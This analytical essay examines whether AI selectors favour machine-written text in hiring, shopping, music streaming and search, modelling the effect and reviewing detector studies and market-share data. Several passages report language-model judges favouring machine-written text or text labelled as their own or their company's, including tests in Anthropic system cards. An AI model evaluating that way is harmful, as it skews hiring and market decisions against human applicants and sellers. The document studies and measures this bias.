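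The programme didn't use detection software, so any penalty for AI use had to come from the readers' own suspicions. In a separate test, the researchers asked five admissions officers to judge how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would correctly identify the AI-written one about 70% of the time. They also gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The applicants may still have differed in unmeasured ways, so the size of the penalty is uncertain.

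AI use rose by about 20 percentage points a year while this penalty was in force. Rejected applicants don't learn which essay counted against them, so they have no reason to change how they write. A low h can slow the spread of machine-written text only if the people who lose find out why, or if losing removes them from the market.

A slight human distaste for machine-written text can offset the models' preference where models make few of the decisions. With a p of 0.60 and 5% of decisions delegated, as estimated for shopping, the shift stops if people choose machine-written text 49.5% of the time. With 41% delegated, the rough estimate for the first cut in hiring, that share would have to fall to 43%.

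Evaluators can also change the rules, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reviews two examples. After the programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part. In another study, applicants could choose between a human and an AI evaluator. *When the Scaffold Stays On* concludes that this choice restored some of the lost signal, because stronger and weaker applicants chose differently. Offering a human evaluator also lowers q whenever someone accepts.

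Not all writing help makes applications less useful. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites evidence that non-generative writing software increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

### Labels

The admissions officers had to guess who wrote each essay. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested what happens when a label tells the selector who wrote a passage. They had models write competing versions of 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Selectors then chose the passage that better matched the style, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose the machine-written passage.

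| Selectors and writers | No labels | Correctly labelled as AI | Falsely labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models judging texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |
| 13 models judging texts by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 556 people judging texts by GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Changing the label from AI to human raised the models' rate by 26 percentage points in the larger test and 34 in the smaller one, compared with 14 points for people. Haverals and Martin also cite earlier experiments in which people found the same article less trustworthy, or the same music less moving, when they believed a machine had made it.

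One of the exercises bans the letter "e", a rule anyone can check by looking for the letter. Queneau's translator followed it, but GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when the label said a person had written it. People did the opposite, choosing it 39% of the time with the correct label and 18% with the false one, though only about 30 people saw each label.

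A model can favour both machine style and text labelled as human-written, because the style affects how the text reads while the label triggers what the model has learned about AI writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that models picked up people's low opinion of machine creativity in training. When text has no label, only its style can have an effect.

In the larger test, the odds of choosing the machine-written passage were 1.20 without labels and 0.66 with correct labels, so correct labels multiplied the odds by about 0.55. If they had the same effect elsewhere, a probability p of 0.60 of choosing machine-written text would fall to 0.45, and the shift would reverse wherever models make the choices. A p of 0.78 would fall only to 0.66, and machine-written text would continue to spread.

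The effect may well be weaker for lamps than for literature, where readers care more about who the author is. It may also depend on what the label says. Pagan and colleagues cite a study in which Claude favoured text labelled as its own, and Gemini favoured text falsely labelled as Claude's. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested a related attitude by asking models how much they trust human experts and algorithms. In a repeat with newer models in January 2026, most showed no significant difference in trust, and the one exception, GPT-5, trusted algorithms more.

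Labels also give sellers a reason to lie. In the larger test, a machine-written passage did better with a false human label than with no label, so a system that relies on disclosure would put honest sellers at a disadvantage. A platform that can detect machine-made work doesn't need disclosure, and one music streaming service already leaves such tracks out of its recommendations.

### What competition can correct

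Gary Becker argued that an employer who turns away able workers from one group has to pay more for equally able workers from another. An unbiased rival can hire the rejected workers for less, undercut the biased firm and take its customers. If companies dropped biased AI selectors because of similar costs, the average p would fall even if no model changed.

How fast this happens depends on how much a biased selector harms the firm, and the harm can be tiny. In the earlier example of a large employer, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations gives machine-written applications 60 of 100 places, although both groups are equally able. If the scores measure ability perfectly apart from the bonus, the average ability of the people hired falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, because the applicants who lose their places and those who replace them are close to the cut-off. With a bonus of 0.48, the highest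 value estimated from the résumé simulation, human-written applications get only 27 places, but average ability falls by only about 0.05.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers on Freelancer.com would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability. At that price, the smaller bias costs an employer about 50 cents per job and the larger one about $2.80. Mistakes in permanent hiring are much more expensive, but a company would still struggle to notice the smaller bias. It would have to make more than 20,000 hires with each of two screeners to reliably detect a drop of 0.01 standard deviations in average ability, even if it could measure each hire's ability perfectly.

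Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market in which cover letters carry no information also suggests that employers may have little reason to fix a bad selection process. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but their total gain from hiring rose by less than 1% because wages fell by 5%. Workers' total gain fell by about 4%. The simulation concerns missing information rather than bias, and it applies to a site where many people compete for small jobs.

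The later economic models that Laurito and colleagues cite drop Becker's assumption of perfect competition. In some, workers have to search for jobs, and an applicant who can't tell which employers are unbiased may accept a worse offer before finding one. The unbiased employer then gains little from its fairness. Other models assume that employers are not fully rational, which seems realistic when detecting a bias takes thousands of hires.

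Imperfect information can also make a bias self-fulfilling. If most of the capable applicants start using models because screeners reward it, the remaining human-written applications may come from weaker applicants on average. An accurate screener would then have a valid reason to prefer machine-written text.

Becker's mechanism also needs a lasting group of undervalued workers for unbiased firms to hire, but here applicants can leave that group by using a model. As more of them do so, firms gain less from selecting without bias.

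### Competition between groups

Becker's argument concerns firms that differ in how they choose, while *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* looks at groups that differ in how they use AI. In its simulation, people try to learn from the most skilled person they can find, and most fall short of that person's skill. AI reduces the average shortfall but also makes people's results more alike. Both effects are stronger for people who let AI do most of the work than for those who only take its suggestions.

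In one version of the simulation, letting AI do the work halves both people's typical shortfall from the person they copy and the spread of their results. Taking AI suggestions cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by only 5%. Suppose people without AI typically fall 5 points short, with a spread of 1. In a group of 1,000 that lets AI do the work, the average member ends up 2.2 points below the person they all copied, compared with 3.5 points in a group of the same size that takes suggestions. But the best member of the first group beats that person by only 1.2 points, while the best member of the second does so by 3.1.

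Each generation learns from the best member of the previous one, so the group with more variety eventually does better. In the published simulation, this took 18 generations. But individuals copy whichever way of using AI gives better results now. If everyone can learn from everyone else, letting AI do the work spreads through the whole population before the advantage of variety can appear.

Group boundaries give that advantage time to develop. In one run with three groups, taking suggestions became dominant when people learned within their own group 85% of the time. Across 100 runs, with different settings, the threshold was above 90%. This reaction changes whom people copy, but not p, h or q.

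The researchers acknowledge that nobody has firmly validated the underlying model with real data, and they assume that everyone uses one general AI system whose effects never change. The simulation also has no selector that prefers machine-written text. Such a selector would increase the immediate reward for letting AI do the work, so the boundaries would probably have to be even stronger. Online sellers have very weak boundaries because they can read one another's listings at any time. A research field with its own journals, or a literary scene in a small language, may be better protected, but less so if its members use the same few assistants as everyone else.

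### Corrections by developers

Developers could lower p directly by training the preference out of their models. Most of the available evidence concerns a narrower bias, a model's preference for its own company's work. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of this bias. Anthropic told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether they rated it more favourably. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly did, and Sonnet 4.6 did to a lesser extent. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

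The newer models did better, but Haiku is also Anthropic's small model, so these results can't show whether training removed the bias or larger models have less of it. Anthropic has kept testing for related problems, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on "self-recognition bias".

Tests with and without labels can give different results for the same model. Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts it believed Claude had written. But in the study by Pagan and colleagues, where it saw cover letters alongside CVs and wasn't told who wrote the letters, it had essentially no preference for its own. A developer who removes a bias towards a label may therefore leave a bias towards a style in place, or vice versa.

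Other tests of 2026 models have mixed results. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, did not rate their own company's code more favourably. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) still say that model judges favour their own and related models' output, which distorts evaluations and hinders development.

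A model could show no bias toward its own company in any test and still choose machine-written lamp listings 78% of the time. In résumé screening, instructions and majority voting reduced this broader preference for machine-written text, but an employer would have to test both methods again with every new model.

A correction that works for one task may fail for another. Pagan and colleagues ranked the nine evaluators by how much the choice of writing model affected their judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected when it saw only cover letters and the least affected when it also saw CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 was considerably more affected with the CVs than without them.

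The same study does give developers something specific to work on. Measurable features, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, accounted for most of the evaluators' preferences, and the study found little sign of a hidden "fingerprint" beyond them. But training a model to ignore these features would have a drawback, because a letter that addresses the job can also be more useful to an employer.

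## Comparing predictions with observed market shares

Machine-written work has become more common almost everywhere researchers have counted it. The argument from biased selection predicts this increase, but low production costs would cause it even if every selector were neutral.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted the new pages that the Internet Archive captured from websites before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical site with mostly machine-written text had 2.3 times as many new pages after the release, while the typical site among the rest had 0.7 times as many. If one site of each kind had published equally often before the release, the mostly machine-written site would now supply 77% of their combined new pages, even if no reader or assistant preferred its pages.

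### Supply and attention

A simple identity separates what producers make from what selectors do with it:

odds in attention = odds in supply × relative success per item

Relative success is the average attention per machine-written item divided by the average per human-written item. Attention here can mean sales, streams, readers or places in search results.

Suppose a site has 1,000 lamp listings, 200 of them machine-written, and every listing sells equally well. Sellers then add another 200 machine-written listings. The machine-written share of listings rises from 20% to 33%, and so does its share of sales, although relative success is still 1. If each machine-written listing sold 1.5 times as well as a human-written one, the ratio of machine-written to human-written sales would be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a 43% share of sales. Only the increase from 33% to 43% would be due to buyers'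 choices.

Even a relative success of 1.5 wouldn't prove that selectors are biased, because machine-written listings might be for cheaper lamps or come from sellers who advertise more. But if relative success is well below 1, greater attention per listing can't explain a growing supply of machine-written listings.

### Music on Deezer

The clearest public figures on both how much AI content is supplied and how much attention it gets come from music. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

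If half of uploads are AI-generated, the odds of AI to human tracks are 1 among uploads. Among streams they are between 0.010 and 0.031, so an AI track gets one to three streams for every hundred that a human track gets. If 85% of the AI tracks' streams are fake, their genuine streams are only 0.15% to 0.45% of the total, and their relative success is less than 0.005.

This comparison is unfair to AI music because it sets new uploads against streams of the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. A better comparison would use AI's share of the catalogue, but the number of AI tracks is uncertain. Deezer (2026) counted 13.4 million in 2025, and Wendel reports a total of 42 million detected by August 2026. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* puts the catalogue at 120 million songs, which would make the AI share between 11% and 35%. The magazine's own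 figure of roughly 1% is an arithmetic error. The 35% figure is probably too high, because Deezer announced in July that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for six months.

| Measure of supply | Odds in supply | Relative success, all streams | Relative success, without fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of new uploads | 1 | 0.010–0.031 | 0.002–0.005 |
| 42 million of 120 million tracks | 0.54 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.003–0.009 |
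| 13.4 million of 120 million tracks | 0.13 | 0.08–0.25 | 0.01–0.04 |

Relative success is far below 1 in every row. But most new human tracks also find few listeners, so the best test would compare human and AI tracks uploaded in the same month. Deezer hasn't published those figures.

Deezer itself also selects against AI music by keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. This policy probably isn't the whole explanation. If AI tracks did as well as human ones everywhere else, recommendations and playlists would have to supply 96% of all listening to lower relative success to 0.04. The policy may have a larger indirect effect, though, because a song that nobody recommends has little chance of becoming popular.

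An artificial sound doesn't seem to be the reason these tracks get so little listening time. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs and one human song apart. Fully AI-generated music is in 57% of people's playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, but 74% of streaming users don't think they have any in theirs (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). AI music can therefore reach most listeners and still get very little of their time. Many uploaders may not be looking for listeners, since Deezer considers fraud the main purpose of these uploads.

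### Machine-written text on the web

No service publishes equally good figures for text, so researchers estimate both supply and attention with *detectors*, programs that classify text as human or machine-written. Detectors can flag human text as machine-written (a false positive) or miss machine-written text.

Four recent studies measure supply using samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers newly published English articles. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers English pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers pages in all languages and corrects its estimates for detector errors. He and Govindan classified whole sites by testing 15 pages from each.

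| What the study counted | Machine-written share | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | 50% | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2% |
| English pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% | About 1% | Not measured |
| English-only pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 33% after correction | 4.5% | 0–34%, depending on the test |
| Newly archived English sites, first half of 2026 (He and Govindan) | 21% | 0.12% | About 2% for older models |

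The miss rate in the last row no longer holds for new models. He and Govindan's method missed every test site they generated with five of the newest, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so their 21% is a lower bound.

The 10% and 33% figures are hard to reconcile, because both studies used the same detector on English pages. If the detector missed a third of machine-written pages, the 10% would rise only to about 14%, so missed pages explain little of the difference. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the detector's threshold and the text analysed. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and their threshold flagged more human-written pages as machine-written before correction.

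The comparison also has to separate new pages from old ones. In the Pew sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing, though Pew Research Center notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date.

Machine-written pages can keep rising as a share of all pages after their share of new pages has levelled off. A site that starts with 1,000 human-written pages and adds 200 a year, half of them machine-written, would be 8% machine-written after one year, 19% after three and 25% after five, with no change in production or selection. Something similar may be happening with articles, since Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

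For the web as a whole, however, Visokay and colleagues found that growth is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since then. If production were constant, growth would slow down. Other kinds of pages may be catching up with articles, or owners may be rewriting old pages. In a study by He and Govindan, 14% of the sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release showed a shift towards machine-like text. When they shuffled the pages' dates, only 1% did.

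#### Search results and citations

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that 14% of the articles in Google's results in June 2025 were machine-written. Its detector had a false-positive rate of 4.2% and missed 0.6% of machine text. A simple correction gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

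For Google, that is (0.14 − 0.042) / 0.952, or about 10%. Relative success then depends almost entirely on the measure of supply. It is about 0.11 if supply is measured by new articles, half of which were machine-written. The growth rate that Visokay and colleagues estimate implies that about 20% of English pages contained AI text in June 2025, which gives 0.44. The Pew figure for .com pages at that time was about 6%, which gives 1.7. Machine-written text therefore appears under-represented in Google's results by the first two measures and over-represented by the third.

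Comparing positions within the results avoids this problem. Only 7% of first-place articles were machine-written, or about 3% after the same correction, so their odds of being machine-written were about a quarter of those for the results as a whole. When Graphite picked one machine-written and one human-written page for the same search, the human-written page also tended to rank higher. Graphite, a marketing agency that sells help with search rankings, acknowledges that many other things affect rank. For example, machine-written pages may be newer or have fewer links, so these findings don't show that Google ranks them lower because of their prose.

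Bing ranked mostly machine-written sites almost as high as other sites in 2025. For how-to questions, He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the sites in its results. Their average position was 11.7, compared with 11.2 for the others.

AI search engines are closer to the lamp example because a model helps choose which pages to cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the sources they could check as machine-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The detector made no errors on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of machine-written sources in the search results, the true average would be about 23%.

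We can't infer a preference from these shares without knowing which pages each engine had to choose from. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* by accounting for search rank. They found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited machine-written pages more often than human-written pages of the same rank. The difference came mainly from citations that were not among the search results the researchers had retrieved. The detector company Originality.ai similarly found, in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, that 7.7% of the citations from Google's top 100 results were machine-written, compared with 12.8% of those from elsewhere.

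This is the best field evidence that a model selector favours machine-written text, but it is observational. The cited pages may have answered the question more directly. The same pattern would appear if the summaries tend to cite plain, well-organised writing and the detector often flags such writing as machine-written when a human wrote it.

None of these studies measures readership. Links are a poor substitute, but they allow a rough estimate. Visokay and colleagues use PageRank, which measures how often someone following links at random would land on a site. The most central sites account for about 30% of these visits, and 11.6% of their pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central sites. Weighting pages by PageRank would lower the overall share with AI text from 24% to somewhere between 15% and 21%, for a relative success of 0.6 to 0.9. Most of the central sites earned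 their links long before ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence of what readers prefer today.

### Separating selection, drift and production

Linguists have a good method for ruling out chance. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues studied competing forms in English, such as "dived" and "dove", using large collections of dated texts. They measured each form's share in successive periods and rescaled every change:

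rescaled change = (x₂ − x₁) / √(2x₁(1 − x₁)t)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the shares at the start and end of a period of length t. Chance moves a share more when it is near 50% and when more time passes, so the division makes changes comparable across different shares and periods. If drift is the only cause, the rescaled changes should average about zero. A standard statistical test then shows whether their average is too far from zero to be explained by chance.

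Suppose two styles of lamp description each go from 10% to 30% of listings in five steps. The first passes through 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, and the second through 25%, 8%, 28% and 12%. The test rejects drift for the first style but not for the second.

Newberry and colleagues could reject drift for some changes in English but not for others, and chance had a larger effect on rare words. They also looked for the causes of selection. For example, the rise of "dove" may be related to people using the rhyming word "drove" more often.

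The share of machine-written text has risen steadily across billions of pages, which chance alone would not produce, so drift is easy to reject. But the test, like Guerrero Montero and colleagues' estimate of s, also counts the low cost of machine writing as selection. It is harder to separate selectors' preferences from changes in what producers make.

On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dash use rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. People may have picked up the habit from machine-written text. But if 35% of the pages were machine-written, an average of about 21 em dashes per 10,000 words on those pages would account for the whole increase without any change in human writing. To find out whether human writing changed, researchers would have to track the punctuation of people known to write without AI.

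A shop could separate production from selection if it recorded four things about each listing: who wrote it and when, which listings appeared next to it, whether a person or a model made each choice, and what the seller did afterwards. Researchers could then compare listings that were posted in the same month. If the shop also showed some listings in random order, they could separate the effect of a listing's text from that of its position. Public data contain none of this for product listings.

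Detectors can't fill the gap, partly because their errors change over time. Data from He and Govindan show a dip in machine-written sites in the second half of 2025, which they suspect occurred because their detector can't recognise text from newer models. A researcher who treated the dip as real might conclude that selectors had begun selecting against machine-written text.

### An estimate for product listings

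The earlier estimates of p, h, q and the number of rounds per year can still give a rough prediction to compare with what happened. Nobody has measured the machine-written share of product listings, so the nearest substitute is the share of .com pages that contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share rose from 7.0% in early 2024 to 29.5% in August 2026. Many of these pages aren't listings, and AI only edited some of them.

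The prediction uses paired contests and starts at 7%. The values of p are the low, middle and high results from the paired-choice tests. For q, 5% is the rough estimate for shopping and 20% is the upper bound from Salesforce. The range for h assumes that a third of people's choices depend on wording and the rest on price, ratings and other factors. That assumption changes the human baselines from 0.36 to about 0.45 for GPT-4's product descriptions and from 0.61 to about 0.54 for its abstracts. The numbers of rounds are guesses.

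The last two columns show the machine-written share after two and a half years if one input is low or high and the others keep their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share if only this is low | Share if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-preference rate (p) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Human baseline (h) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 3.0% | 15% |
| Delegated share (q) | 1% | 5% | 20% | 7.1% | 10% |
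| Rounds per year | 2 | 4 | 12 | 7.3% | 9.2% |

With all four inputs at their middle values, the share rises from 7% to only 7.7%. It falls to 4.3% with all four low and reaches 94% with all four high.

The human baseline has the largest effect of any input on the middle estimate, because people still make 95% of the choices. It is also the only input that can reverse the direction of change on its own. In the high scenario, lowering h to 0.45 reduces the final share from 94% to 16%. Having two rounds a year instead of twelve would reduce it about as much, to 15%. Extra rounds have a large effect only when selectors strongly favour one kind of text.

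The observed 29.5% lies within this very wide range, so selection may have had a substantial effect. But the middle estimate accounts for less than one percentage point of the 22.5-point rise. Assuming choices from a large pool instead of paired contests would raise the prediction only to 8.7%. With the other inputs at their middle values, models would have had to determine about 90% of purchases to produce the whole rise. Even 5% is probably too high for early 2024, when few people shopped with an assistant.

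Convenience explains the rise much more easily. If selectors were neutral and 2.7% of the remaining human-written pages switched to machine writing every three months, the machine-written share would rise from 7% to 29.5% in the same time. A stronger preference among human buyers could also contribute, but h would have to be about 0.59, above the high value.

Selection could matter more in future as people delegate more of their shopping. At today's middle values, it would raise the machine-written share of a market from 30% to about 34% in five years. If q rose to 20%, the share would reach about 49%. Both forecasts assume that people are neutral, and if h were 0.45, the share would fall in both cases. A blind test of current listings with about 2,400 independent choices by real shoppers would measure h to within two percentage points and narrow the estimate more than another measurement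 of p would.
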